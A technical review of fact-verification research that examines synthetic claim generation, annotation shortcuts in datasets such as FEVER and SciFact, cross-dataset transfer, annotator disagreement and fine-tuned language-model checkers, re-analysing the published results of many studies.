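Without target examples, training on claims generated by BART-gen gives scores 24.9% higher on average than training on the full FEVER set. Nearly all of that gain comes from PubHealth, where the score rises 48 points. On the other four targets, the average rises from 48.7 to 50.2, or 3%, and the score on SciFact sentences falls. Generated claims help more than an equal number of FEVER claims, beating a FEVER subset of the same size by about 9 points on those four targets.

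The PubHealth score of 69.82 is only about two points below that of a model trained on all of PubHealth. Pan and colleagues suggest that PubHealth's training set lacks NEI claims and that BART-gen supplies them. That can't explain the lead over the model trained on FEVER, whose training set has plenty of NEI claims. A more likely reason is that BART-gen's model was trained on journalists' judgments paired with all three verdicts, so that kind of text no longer leads it to predict NEI.

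With 150 target examples, models trained on FEVER do better than those trained on BART-gen on three of the five targets. They lead by 8 points on Climate-FEVER passages, 16 on SciFact abstracts and 17 on SciFact sentences, where their lead was under two points without the target examples. Adding the target examples improves the models trained on generated claims by less than two points on average.

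Pan and colleagues blame incorrect labels. Two annotators checked 90 generated claims from each of four datasets and found that about 30% did not match the verdict BART-gen was given. The most common error was confusion between refuted and NEI. QACG mostly controls the verdict by controlling the answer, but BART-gen is only given a target verdict and can generate a claim that doesn't match it. About 5% of the claims were incomplete or unreadable, and many others were trivial, such as a claim that someone "was a person".

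Wrong labels would explain why the generated data is poor, but it's less clear that they explain why 150 correct labels don't fix it. Easy claims may be just as harmful, because a model can label them correctly without learning to compare two statements closely.

### Claims written by large language models

By 2025, researchers were using large language models to write the claims, and the labels had become much more accurate. In *SynClaimEval* (Elaraby and Maheswari, 2025), GPT-4o summarised long documents, wrote claims that the summaries supported, and then altered the claims so that the documents contradicted or didn't support them. Annotators checked 540 claims and agreed with 97% to 99% of the intended labels for each kind.

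Even with clean labels, training on these claims did not reliably help. It improved Llama 3.1-8B in some settings but mostly lowered the scores of Qwen 2.5-7B, which started out stronger. In all six set-ups, Qwen's F1 on FinDVer, a set of claims about financial reports, fell from 66 to between 60 and 62. It fell even on the researchers' own test set, from 86 to 82 or less, and rose only on a collection of summary sentences, by two or three points.

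Generated claims seem to help most where there is little human-labelled data, although averages can hide large differences. In *Beyond Translation*, Chung, Cobo and Serna (2025) used Mistral-7B to write claims from Wikipedia in English, Spanish and German. They kept the 2.2 million claims whose intended verdict was confirmed by a second model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. In English, that check removed 63% of the refuted claims and 21% of the NEI ones, so refuted claims were still the hardest to generate.

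Adding the generated claims to FEVER's training data raised English macro-F1 from 75.0 to 75.7, and adding them to VitaminC's lowered it from 85.1 to 84.6. On X-Fact, which comes from fact-checking websites in 25 languages and has fewer than 2,000 examples per language, the paper reports a rise from 30.8 to 51.1. Both scores are averages of Spanish, which rose from 26.1 to 66.6, and German, which stayed at 35.6. Without Spanish, the average gain across the remaining 12 languages with published scores was two points.

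In *Enhancing Health Fact-Checking with LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) added generated examples to data from PubHealth and SciFact and trained SciBERT on the mixture. GPT-4 Turbo summarised each source document, a language model split the summary into single facts, and a table recorded which sentences of the document supported each fact. For each example, a program drew a random share of the document's sentences and picked a fact as the claim. It labelled the claim "true" if any of the chosen sentences supported the fact, and "false" otherwise.

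They report F1 gains of up to 1.9 points on PubHealth and 4.9 on SciFact, where F1 measures only the "true" class. Each gain is the best result from ten settings for the share of sentences, which they compared on the test data. On PubHealth, they tried all ten settings with training sets of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 examples. Only 13 of the 30 results beat training without generated claims, and for the two smaller sets the average over the ten settings is lower than without them.

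The SciFact gain comes mostly from the model answering "true" more often. Of the 338 test claims, 216 are true, so always answering "true" gives an F1 of 78.0. The model without generated data scored 74.1, and the best one with it scored 79.2. The published precision and recall imply that the model without generated data correctly labelled about 56 of the 122 false claims, while the best one with it correctly labelled about 16. Averaged over both classes, the F1 falls from roughly 62 to 51.

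The method itself probably causes this. The best SciFact setting used all of a document's sentences, so nearly every fact had a supporting sentence and nearly every generated label was "true". In the other settings, a generated "false" claim is one that the selected sentences don't mention. That is closer to NEI than to SciFact's false claims, which contradict their evidence.

### Testing on claims from the same generator

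In *FISCAL*, Sharma, Saberi and colleagues (2025) extracted claims about figures from financial documents and used language models to create variations. Some prompts reworded the claim or summarised the document, while others deleted the evidence, changed a value, moved it to another year or company, or inserted a contradicting sentence. The researchers kept only the examples on which two language-model checkers agreed. They then fine-tuned MiniCheck-7B, a language model built for checking claims against documents, on 14,304 examples and tested it on both their own generated claims and claims from other sources.

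| Test set | F1 before | F1 after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISCAL's own test set | 67.27 | 86.43 | 19.16 |
| FinDVer | 59.69 | 70.53 | 10.84 |
| Fin-Fact | 53.14 | 60.69 | 7.55 |

The gains on the two outside test sets are 57% and 39% of the gain on FISCAL's own test set. The model started lower on both outside sets, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain the smaller gains.

FISCAL's test set comes from documents that the model did not see in training, but the same prompts produced both the training and test examples. In one test example, the claim gives Lockheed Martin's retained earnings for 2020, and the generator has inserted a sentence about a later audit adjustment into the middle of the balance sheet. A model could learn that a stray sentence among the figures means "not supported" without comparing any numbers, but real misstatements rarely contain such a clue. Sharma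 and colleagues acknowledge that their edits can't fully capture the complexity of real reporting errors, which may involve a shift in the narrative or missing context.

Their test of which prompts matter has the same weakness. Without the reworded claims in the training data, F1 on FISCAL's own test set dropped to 66.86, slightly below the score before any fine-tuning. Training on reworded claims may teach a model something useful about finance, or it may only prepare the model for a test full of them. Repeating the comparison on FinDVer would help to distinguish these explanations.

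The scores on outside datasets are also less impressive than the gains. Judging from the published precision, recall and accuracy, about 62% of the claims in Fin-Fact are supported, so always answering "supported" would be about as accurate as the fine-tuned model, which is right 62.6% of the time. The model is better than that comparison suggests, because 87% of the claims it labels supported are correct, but it misses more than half of the supported claims.

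Holding out whole documents or tables doesn't remove the problem. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) describes 78,503 claims that a Qwen3 model wrote from OECD statistical tables. At least 10% of the tables appear only in the test set, which the paper treats as a test on a new domain. The figures in that test are new, but the same model wrote all the claims. It was also one of the two judges of their correctness, so it may have approved its own errors.

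In Elaraby and Maheswari's results, the advantage of training on generated claims rather than general human-written data shrank from nine points on their own test set to two on FinDVer, whose claims came from elsewhere. The human-written data were 16,892 pairs from ANLI, a collection of short texts with no particular connection to their documents. On their own test set, Llama scored 81 after training on a mixture of generated claims and 72 after training on ANLI, and the 72 was lower than its score without fine-tuning. On FinDVer the scores were 63 and 61, both above the 55 that Llama got without fine-tuning.

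## Tests of what a dataset teaches that does not carry over

The sentences that FISCAL's generator inserted into balance sheets are one example of a shortcut, and claims written by people can contain shortcuts too. The simplest way to look for them is to train a model on claims and verdicts without the evidence, then test it on new claims from the same dataset. The model can't check these claims against evidence, so any accuracy above guessing comes from the wording of the claims or from general knowledge.

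SciFact's verdicts are hard to predict from the claims alone. In this claim-only test, Wadden and colleagues hid the evidence from RoBERTa-large, and it chose the right verdict for 44.5% of the development examples, compared with 75.7% when it could read the evidence. Always answering "supported" would be right for about 41%. The expert who wrote SciFact's false claims had avoided obvious words like "not".

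Showing the model only the abstract, without the claim, gave 53.3%, 12 points better than always answering "supported". One possible reason is that annotators picked the evidence sentences for supported and refuted claims, while a word-matching program picked those for NEI claims, so the two kinds of sentence may read differently.

Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, ran the claim-only test on four datasets, two of which have not yet appeared in this report. AVeriTeC contains claims from fact-checking websites, and ClimateCheck pairs social-media claims about the climate with scientific abstracts. The figures below are macro-F1 scores for a very simple classifier, logistic regression on word counts that give rare words more weight.

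| Dataset | Random guessing | Claim-only classifier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 23.3 | 37.1 | 13.7 |
| SciFact | 33.2 | 39.6 | 6.5 |
| ClimateCheck | 32.8 | 59.5 | 26.7 |
| Climate-FEVER | 21.8 | 36.8 | 15.0 |

SciFact again has the fewest clues to the correct label. On ClimateCheck, this classifier beat every system that retrieved evidence, the best of which scored 32.0. The Climate-FEVER figure is less certain because the published accuracies are consistent with a test set of only 154 claims.

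Usmanova and colleagues interpret these gains as signs of shortcuts, but some of them may come from real knowledge. They also gave claims without evidence to the language model Llama 3.1 70B, which they had not trained on any of the datasets, so it couldn't have learned their quirks that way. It scored 43.4 on AVeriTeC, 20 points above random guessing and higher than the trained classifier, possibly because it had read about many of those claims in pretraining. On Climate-FEVER it scored 17.5, below random guessing.

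### Wording that gives away the verdict in FEVER

Models can predict verdicts from claims alone much more accurately on FEVER than on SciFact. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on FEVER claims without the evidence. It chose the correct verdict out of three 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The leading system from the FEVER competition, which reads the evidence, scored 69.7%.

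Stronger models make better use of the evidence but learn no more from the claims. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), Thorne and Vlachos report that RoBERTa scored 61.5% on FEVER with claims alone and 88.9% with evidence. The claim-only model gets about half as many points above chance as the model with evidence. Without the "not enough info" claims, the scores were 79.1% and 92.2%. The claim-only model then gets nearly 70% as many points above chance, if the two remaining verdicts are equally common. Two-verdict tests give higher scores partly because FEVER's claims make "supported" and "refuted" easy to tell apart.

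To find the cues, Schuster and colleagues ranked pairs of neighbouring words by how strongly they go with a verdict. Their measure, local mutual information, is

LMI(*w*, *l*) = p(*w*, *l*) × log( p(*l* | *w*) / p(*l*) )

where *w* is the word pair and *l* the verdict. The logarithm is large when the word pair makes the verdict much more likely than usual, and the first factor favours pairs that occur often. For "refuted", the top pair is "did not". In the training set, 83% of its occurrences are in refuted claims, although only about 20% of all training claims are refuted. "Yet to", "refused to" and "failed to" are also near the top, and all of them are at least as strongly tied to "refuted" in the development set.

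This pattern arises because annotators made false claims by altering true ones, and negation is the easiest change. By the paper's estimate, such wording could affect about 34% of refuted claims, 33% of supported claims and 16% of NEI claims in the development set.

General knowledge explains less of the claim-only score than what the model learns from FEVER's claims does. Schuster and colleagues trained an older sentence model on the claims alone. It scored 57.3% with word representations learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones. The version with random representations had no outside knowledge of what any word means, so it must have learned nearly all it knew from FEVER's claims.

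### Test pairs that cancel the cue

A claim-only test shows how much a model could get from the claim. It doesn't show how far a model that also sees the evidence relies on it. For that, Schuster and colleagues built a test set in which each claim appears once with each verdict. One FEVER claim calls Telemundo an English-language television network, and the evidence, which calls it Spanish-language, refutes the claim. The researchers wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence with the languages swapped, which makes four pairs:

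| | Evidence: Telemundo is Spanish-language | Evidence: Telemundo is English-language |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: it is English-language | refuted | supported |
| Claim: it is Spanish-language | supported | refuted |

A model that looks only at the claim gives the same verdict to every pair in a row, so it gets exactly half of the pairs right. The full set has 956 pairs, made from 239 original ones. Two people labelled a sample of 285 pairs and agreed with the intended verdicts in 94% of cases.

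FEVER-trained models do much worse on this test set. The leading competition system's accuracy fell from 81.8% on FEVER's supported and refuted development claims to 58.7%, and BERT's fell from 86.2% to 58.3%. The leading system may have done even worse on the new pairs, because the researchers started only from pairs it had judged correctly. The paper's introduction gives 58.7% as the accuracy on the whole set, but its results table gives it as the accuracy on the new pairs. If it covers all 956 pairs, the system got only about 45% of the 717 new ones right.

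Schuster and colleagues then tried to remove the cue from the training data by giving more weight to examples that break the pattern, such as supported claims containing "did not". After re-weighting, only 35% of the weight for "did not" fell on refuted claims, about what chance would give with three verdicts. BERT's score on the symmetric set rose only from 58.3% to 61.6%, so two-word phrases can't be the only cues the model learned.

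Later methods did better by targeting everything a claim-only model can learn. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) describes one that trains the main model together with a claim-only model and multiplies their probabilities. When the claim-only model is confident of the right verdict, the main model learns little from that example. This raised BERT's symmetric score by 9.8 points, to 66.3%, but lowered its score on ordinary FEVER claims by 1.5 points. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) replaces the claim-only model with a small, weak model, so nobody has to know the shortcut in advance. Its best result was 60.0%, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 55.1% for ordinary BERT. These scores are all far below the roughly 85% that the same models reach on FEVER's own claims.

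### VitaminC's paired evidence

The symmetric set was too small to train on, and writing a larger one by hand would have been expensive. Wikipedia's edit history is a cheaper source of contrasting evidence. In 2019, Schuster and colleagues gave the example of a claim that the tennis player Simona Halep had never won Wimbledon, which was true until July 2019. The page from before her win supports the claim, and the updated page refutes it.

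VitaminC, the dataset introduced in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021), applies this idea on a large scale. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay collected over 100,000 Wikipedia revisions that changed a fact, and added artificial ones. Annotators wrote some claims that only the passage before the revision supports and others that only the passage after it supports. A model can therefore infer little about the verdict from the wording of the claim alone or the evidence alone.

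A model trained on FEVER correctly changed its verdict in 56% of these contrasting cases. Training on VitaminC raised this to 86%, though the test cases were the same kind as VitaminC's own examples.

The RoBERTa-large model that Pan and colleagues trained on FEVER scored 79.8 on VitaminC in the two-verdict setting. It could hardly have reached that score from the claims alone, so it had clearly learned to use the evidence as well as to spot negations.

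Removing the wording that gives away a claim's verdict did not make VitaminC a better training source for other fields. FEVER keeps such wording and still transfers better to most of the natural datasets in the same study. A shortcut that works only on FEVER does little harm elsewhere if the model has also learned to compare claims with evidence. But if the shortcut identifies every example of one verdict, training does not push the model to learn that comparison. This seems to have happened with SciFact.

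### SciFact and HealthVer in both directions

Kumar trained four models on 1,008 examples from SciFact and, separately, on 1,008 from HealthVer, then tested each model on both datasets. To fine-tune the three that are language models, Kumar stored the original weights at low precision, kept them fixed and trained a small set of added weights (0.58% of the total for Mistral-7B). The table gives macro-F1 across three verdicts.

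| Model | Trained on SciFact, tested on SciFact | Trained on SciFact, tested on HealthVer | Trained on HealthVer, tested on HealthVer | Trained on HealthVer, tested on SciFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLinkBERT | 87.5 | 31.5 | 62.4 | 53.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 86.4 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.8 | 43.2 | 53.6 | 37.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 88.4 | 44.4 | 65.2 | 69.3 |

Models trained on SciFact fall from 86–88 to 32–44 on HealthVer. Mistral-7B trained on HealthVer scores higher on SciFact than on HealthVer itself.

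In Kumar's version of SciFact, all 243 NEI training claims and no others have an empty evidence field, which Kumar says let all four models get every NEI test claim right. HealthVer's NEI claims come with real passages that neither support nor refute them. The SciFact-trained BioLinkBERT labeled one of these 727 claims NEI, 647 supported and 79 refuted.

The scores for the other two verdicts support this explanation. On HealthVer's supported and refuted claims, three of the models score 8 to 12 points lower in average F1 when trained on SciFact than when trained on HealthVer, while Qwen scores almost three points higher. Most of the drop is in the NEI claims. *MultiVerS*, which left out NEI claims, also found a drop of about 16 points when transferring between the two datasets in either direction.

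Kumar also argues that the collapse goes only one way, which would rule out an ordinary difference between the datasets. This argument depends on comparing each transfer score with the model's score on its own training dataset. But SciFact is the easier test in this set-up, where GPT-4o without fine-tuning scores 85.6 on it and 53.2 on HealthVer. A model trained on HealthVer and tested on SciFact therefore gets easier questions, while one trained on SciFact and tested on HealthVer gets harder ones.

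A fairer comparison is with the same model trained on the target dataset. By that measure, Mistral trained on the other dataset scores 20.8 points lower on HealthVer and 19.1 lower on SciFact. The gaps are 29 and 27 points for Phi-3-mini, and 31 and 34 for BioLinkBERT. Only Qwen's gaps are very uneven, at 10 and 49 points, and the larger one is in the direction Kumar calls robust, from HealthVer to SciFact. The empty fields inflate SciFact's in-domain scores and so somewhat exaggerate the gaps on SciFact, but models trained on HealthVer still lose a lot there.

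### Where the empty fields come from

Kumar describes the empty fields as a flaw in SciFact that nobody had reported. SciFact has no annotated evidence for NEI claims, but it links each claim to an abstract. Wadden and colleagues gave NEI claims the sentences from that abstract most similar to the claim, and left the field blank for about half of them in training. A blank field therefore still indicated NEI, but some NEI claims had filled fields. Kumar used only the annotated evidence sentences, so the field was blank for every NEI claim and no others.

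Since the fault comes mostly from how SciFact was prepared and not from its claims, filling in the sentences before training might remove much of it without a switch to another dataset. Kumar didn't test this directly by retraining the models on a version with the fields filled.

When the evidence field is empty, a model can also score better by ignoring what it knows. For the claim "Statins increase blood cholesterol", GPT-4o answered "refuted", which is pharmacologically correct. The official verdict is NEI because there is no evidence, and the fine-tuned Mistral gave that answer. Kumar takes this as a sign that fine-tuning teaches models to attend to the evidence, but a model that only checks whether the field is empty would give the same answer.

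Kumar cites a DeBERTa model trained on SciFact, from *Scientific claim verification with fine-tuned NLI models* (2024) by Košprdić, Ljajić and colleagues, whose score fell by a similar amount, from 88 on SciFact to 48 on HealthVer. Kumar doesn't say how that study handled NEI claims, so it's unclear whether the same empty fields caused the drop.

### Architecture or everything else

Kumar concludes that architecture matters more than the quantity of data because Mistral-7B beat BioLinkBERT on SciFact by 8.5 points with about a tenth as many training examples. The two models do differ in architecture, since Mistral generates text and BioLinkBERT is an encoder. But Mistral is also about 65 times larger, was trained on far more varied text, and had been trained to follow instructions before Kumar fine-tuned it. Any of these differences could account for the lead.

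Architecture is an unlikely explanation. Kumar trained three text generators, Qwen, Phi-3-mini and Mistral, in the same way on the same examples, yet their SciFact scores range from 37.9 to 69.3. That range is almost four times the gap between Mistral and the encoder.

Training settings also affect scores. Kumar tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of added weights for Mistral, and scores on SciFact's validation set ranged from 74.5 to 88.4. Kumar then used Mistral's best combination for the other two language models, though it may have suited them less.

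### Refuted claims transfer worst

Pan and colleagues broke down their three-verdict results by verdict. The zero-shot F1 scores below are averaged over models trained on other datasets, and the in-domain F1 scores are for the model trained on the dataset being tested.

| Dataset | Zero-shot: supported | Zero-shot: refuted | Zero-shot: NEI | In-domain: supported | In-domain: refuted | In-domain: NEI |
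|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER sentences | 42.5 | 28.2 | 44.4 | 91.3 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| VitaminC | 50.1 | 20.4 | 26.0 | 94.4 | 89.4 | 76.4 |
| Climate-FEVER sentences | 28.3 | 19.7 | 64.0 | 62.3 | 46.4 | 79.0 |
| SciFact sentences | 47.4 | 22.2 | 55.7 | 61.9 | 18.5 | 82.5 |
| PubHealth | 21.0 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 43.2 |

"Refuted" has the lowest zero-shot score in every row of the table and in the three passage versions that the table leaves out. In Pan and colleagues' in-domain results, "refuted" is the hardest verdict in only four of the eight datasets (both versions of Climate-FEVER and of SciFact), and NEI is hardest in the other four, although they write that "refuted" is hardest in almost all of them.

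The zero-shot gap partly reflects models that failed to learn the task. "Refuted" is never the most common verdict in these eight datasets, so a model that always predicts its most common training label scores zero on refuted claims. Several of the models in these averages nearly did this.

On SciFact's refuted claims, the transferred models average an F1 of 22.2, lower than the F1 of about 26 that random guessing among three verdicts would give. Random guessing finds a third of the claims with a given verdict, and its precision equals that verdict's share of all claims, *p*, so its F1 is 2*p*/(3*p* + 1).

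Refuted claims aren't always the hardest, though. In Kumar's tests on SciFact, GPT-4o scored 87.7 on refuted claims, 86.8 on supported claims and 82.3 on NEI claims. The weakness on refuted claims is clearest in smaller fine-tuned models such as BioLinkBERT, which scored 77.9 on SciFact's supported claims and 29.1 on its refuted ones after training on all of HealthVer.

FEVER-trained models distinguish supported from refuted claims well in climate and science when "not enough information" (NEI) is removed as an option. Much of their difficulty is therefore in separating "refuted" from NEI, which Pan and colleagues note is also hard for trained annotators.

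Wording cues may add to the problem. A model that has learned to expect "did not" in refuted claims can't use that cue on SciFact, whose false claims avoid such words and often reverse a relationship. In one claim, male prisoners have ten times the self-harm risk of female prisoners, while the evidence shows the reverse. GPT-4o caught the reversal, but the fine-tuned Mistral missed it, apparently because "ten times" appears in both texts. No study here has measured how much of the weakness on refuted claims comes from wording cues and how much from the NEI line.

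### Disagreement among annotators

Some of the errors in transfer tests may belong to the labels. Measures of agreement between annotators usually take the form

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

SciFact's 0.75 is Cohen's kappa, which compares two sets of labels, here on 232 pairs of claim and abstract. Climate-FEVER's 0.334 is Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that allows for any number of annotators. (Usmanova and colleagues call it a kappa.)

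Diggelmann and colleagues divided Climate-FEVER's sentence pairs into ten slices, with alpha ranging from 0.09 to 0.52. The unweighted average of the ten is 0.28, a little lower than the figure for the whole dataset. They say that training improves agreement, citing an alpha of 0.43 on a slice that was the second its two annotators labelled. They also say that pairs of experts agree more, but the two slices they cite have alphas of 0.28 and 0.11.

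In this dataset, NEI can mean that the annotators disagreed, because each sentence is labelled by majority vote and a tie is recorded as NEI. The plan was to collect five votes per sentence, but the average was 2.4, and six of the ten slices had exactly two voters, so every disagreement in those slices was a tie. The two voters disagreed on about 44% of the sentences in those slices, or roughly 2,000 of the dataset's 7,675. These ties make up about 40% of all the sentences labelled NEI.

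For these sentences, an NEI label doesn't mean the annotators agreed that the evidence was insufficient. In many cases, one annotator may have chosen support and the other NEI. A FEVER-trained model that predicts support is then marked wrong, even if it interprets the evidence well. The two-verdict test excludes these sentences, which may partly explain why the FEVER-trained model's score on Climate-FEVER sentences rises from 48.7 to 80.2.

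Usmanova and colleagues looked for labeling problems among the errors that models made on their four datasets. They had two versions of the language model Claude sort 40 errors into model mistakes, annotation mistakes and debatable cases. Both versions classed 38% of the errors as annotation mistakes or debatable cases, though they agreed on the category only 72% of the time. Usmanova and colleagues conclude that label noise alone could explain accuracy gaps of less than about five points on these datasets.

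## Large language models tested on datasets left out of training

Pan and colleagues trained each of their encoders on a single dataset. Since 2025, several groups have instead trained a language model on a pool of verification datasets and tested it on datasets outside the pool. Most of these groups give the model the evidence along with the claim, so they test only how it judges that evidence.

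Large language models can often give verdicts without fine-tuning, which encoders can't do. A high score on a left-out dataset may therefore not come from training on fact-checking data at all, so the useful figure is the gain over the same model before that training.

### LLM-AggreFact and the small checkers

Many of these studies use LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark introduced in *MiniCheck* (2024). It combines 11 datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a claim. Language models wrote most of the claims, for example in summaries of news articles and dialogues or in answers from search engines. *FactCG* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 29,320 test claims in the benchmark, 16,371 of them from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from retrieved documents.

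The benchmark has two verdicts, grounded and ungrounded. "Ungrounded" covers both claims that the document contradicts and claims that it can't settle, so models don't have to separate "refuted" from NEI, a distinction that caused much of the trouble for FEVER-trained encoders. Models are usually scored by balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on grounded claims and their accuracy on ungrounded claims. A model that always gives the same verdict scores 50. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), the public leaderboard takes the unweighted mean of the 11 dataset scores, so the smallest dataset, with 358 claims, counts as much as RAGTruth.

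The 770-million-parameter MiniCheck model was trained on claims with realistic factual errors that GPT-4 generated. It matched GPT-4's accuracy on LLM-AggreFact at about a 400th of the cost.

Lei and colleagues thought that MiniCheck's generated claims were too simple. By their count, 71% of the claims in one part of its training data depended on a single relation in the document, compared with 43% to 51% of the real model-written claims in RAGTruth. To make harder claims, they had GPT-4o list the relations between people, places and things in a document. A program picked a chain of three or four relations, and GPT-4o wrote a claim that covered them. To make an ungrounded pair, GPT-4o deleted one of the relations from the document. This produced 2,068 examples, and another 14,646 came from question-answering datasets whose questions require several facts. The researchers added both sets to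 MiniCheck's training data and trained three small models, called FactCG.

The table gives balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact. Each model estimates the probability that a claim is grounded, and a cut-off turns that probability into a verdict.

| Model | Cut-off tuned for each dataset | Fixed cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, RoBERTa-large | 72.5 | 70.5 |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa-large | 74.4 | 73.5 |
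| FactCG, RoBERTa-large | 75.4 | 73.4 |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa-large | 74.1 | 73.1 |
| FactCG, DeBERTa-large | 77.2 | 75.6 |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5-large | 75.5 | 75.0 |
| FactCG, Flan-T5-large | 76.7 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024), no fine-tuning | 75.9 | 75.9 |

FactCG outperforms GPT-4o, as Lei and colleagues report, only in the first column, where they used labelled validation examples to choose the best cut-off for each of the 11 datasets. GPT-4o didn't get this tuning, so the fixed cut-off is the better test of transfer. With it, GPT-4o is level with the best FactCG model, and the extra training data adds 2.5 points for DeBERTa and nothing for the other two models.

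AlignScore was trained on a much broader dataset, built by converting data from many language tasks into pairs labelled for whether one text follows from another. The RoBERTa versions of MiniCheck and FactCG start from AlignScore's weights, so their results don't show that a small training set can replace a large one. The DeBERTa versions don't use those weights, and with tuned cut-offs they scored 74.1 and 77.2, against 73.4 for AlignScore retrained on DeBERTa. Training on a small amount of data that resembles the task seems to work at least as well as training on a large general pool.

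The averages also hide one dataset, ExpertQA, on which every system in the comparison scores between 57 and 60.

Lei and colleagues also tested whether models combine evidence or rely on shortcuts. They took Wikipedia claims that need at least two evidence sentences and deleted one of those sentences from the document. A model that had combined the sentences should change its verdict from grounded to ungrounded. The DeBERTa version of FactCG did so for 45% of the claims it had first called grounded, and the DeBERTa version of MiniCheck did so for 38%.

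### Three systems before and after training

Three newer studies train larger models on pools of human-labelled claims. *Reasoning-CV* (Zheng and Lee, 2025) fine-tunes a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) and *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same claim, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the better-rated answers more likely.

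For each study, the table shows the average score on the datasets it treats as familiar and the average on those it treats as left out. The scores use different measures, so only the gains are roughly comparable between rows.

| System | Measure | Familiar datasets, before → after | Gain | Left-out datasets, before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-CV, Llama-3-8B | macro-F1 | 70.9 → 82.1 | 11 | 71.3 → 79.7 | 8 |
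| Veri-R1, Qwen2.5-3B | accuracy | 46.1 → 61.2 | 15 | 59.8 → 65.6 | 6 |
| Veri-R1, Llama-3.2-3B | accuracy | 39.3 → 56.2 | 17 | 52.4 → 66.8 | 14 |
| DecomposeRL, Qwen2.5-7B | balanced accuracy | 83.3 → 86.3 | 3 | 68.5 → 69.8 | 1 |

Training improves every model less on the left-out datasets than on the training datasets, and the share of the gain that carries over ranges from about 40% to 85%. Comparing only the final scores would be misleading, because some of the gap can exist before training. DecomposeRL's model scores 16 points lower on the left-out datasets than on the training datasets, but the gap was already 15 points before training.

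### Reasoning-CV: most of the gain is in NEI

Zheng and Lee started with 55,489 examples. Of these, 44,899 came from FEVEROUS and HoVer, which both use Wikipedia, and the rest came from HealthVer. They gave GPT-4o the correct verdict for each example and had it write step-by-step reasoning toward it. They then discarded the examples whose reasoning still ended in the wrong verdict and fine-tuned Llama on the remaining 50,011.

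They then had the fine-tuned model write an argument for every possible verdict on each claim and trained it to prefer the argument for the correct one. Two rounds of this, each starting from the latest version of the model, added 4.3 points on the datasets used in training but only 0.4 on the left-out ones. Nearly all the gain that transferred therefore came from imitating GPT-4o's reasoning.

The left-out datasets were LLM-AggreFact, SciFact and VitaminC. Zheng and Lee tested SciFact and VitaminC once with three verdicts and once with two, counting NEI as refuted. The three-verdict scores rose by 12 to 14 points. The two-verdict scores rose by less than 5 points on average, including a 2.5-point gain on LLM-AggreFact. HealthVer was the only training set with NEI claims, so the model seems to have learned from it when to answer NEI, and much of that carried over to SciFact and VitaminC,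 a better result than the encoders achieved.

The final model still falls well short of what training on the target dataset can achieve. On VitaminC with three verdicts, it scored 66 to 67 and GPT-4o scored 65 to 67. Pan and colleagues' RoBERTa-large, a much older and smaller model, scored 86.8 after training on VitaminC and 62.1 after training on FEVER. The test sets may not match exactly, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of about 20 points. With two verdicts, the Llama model reached 83 to 85, so its main difficulty is probably again matching where VitaminC's annotators drew the line for NEI.

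The second round of preference training seems to have damaged the use of NEI everywhere, not just on unfamiliar claims, where Zheng and Lee warn that more than one round may hurt performance. It lowered all four three-verdict scores on left-out data, but it also lowered the three-verdict score on HealthVer, which is in the training pool, from 67.7 to 65.6. Two-verdict scores mostly stayed level or rose.

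They also write that their models beat GPT-4o on all the left-out test sets, but in their table GPT-4o scores 79.4 on LLM-AggreFact and their best model scores 77.1. These are macro-F1 scores, so they aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's balanced accuracy of 75.9.

The same tables also show transfer from model-written to human-written claims. MiniCheck-7B, a larger version of MiniCheck, scored 76.6 on LLM-AggreFact but only 55.6 on the two-verdict version of HealthVer. Llama scored 71.7 on that version before any fine-tuning.

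### Veri-R1: two models, two different answers

He and colleagues trained on FEVEROUS and EX-FEVER, a Wikipedia dataset whose claims require several facts to verify, and left out FEVER, HoVer and SciFact. Unlike the other two systems, theirs has to find the evidence itself. It searches a fixed collection of texts up to three times, then gives a verdict and a list of evidence. A correct verdict of "supported" or "refuted" earns the full reward only if the model cites all the annotated evidence. This condition doesn't apply to NEI verdicts.

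With Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose by 15 points on FEVER, 19 on SciFact and 9 on HoVer. With Qwen2.5-3B, the gains were 7, 9 and 1 points. The two models had the same training procedure and made similar gains on the datasets used in training, so results from one model aren't enough to determine how well a training pool transfers.

Qwen's gain on SciFact also appears to come entirely from NEI claims, where its accuracy rose from 64% to 90%. Its accuracy on supported and refuted claims, calculated from its overall accuracy and the test set's equal split between verdicts, was about 50% both before and after training. This calculation assumes that the published NEI figures, which are for verdict and evidence together, don't depend on the evidence. Llama improved by about 12 points on supported and refuted claims as well.

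The researchers also fine-tuned both models on reasoning written by GPT-4o. Average accuracy on the left-out datasets fell by 0.4 points for Qwen and rose by 2.2 points for Llama, whereas similar training added 8 points in Reasoning-CV. Zheng and Lee told GPT-4o the correct verdict, used a larger model, and supplied the evidence in the test. Any of these could explain the difference.

Reinforcement learning with the evidence supplied raised Qwen's accuracy on SciFact by 10.7 points. This was slightly more than the gain for the version that had learned to search, although both versions had to search for evidence in the test.

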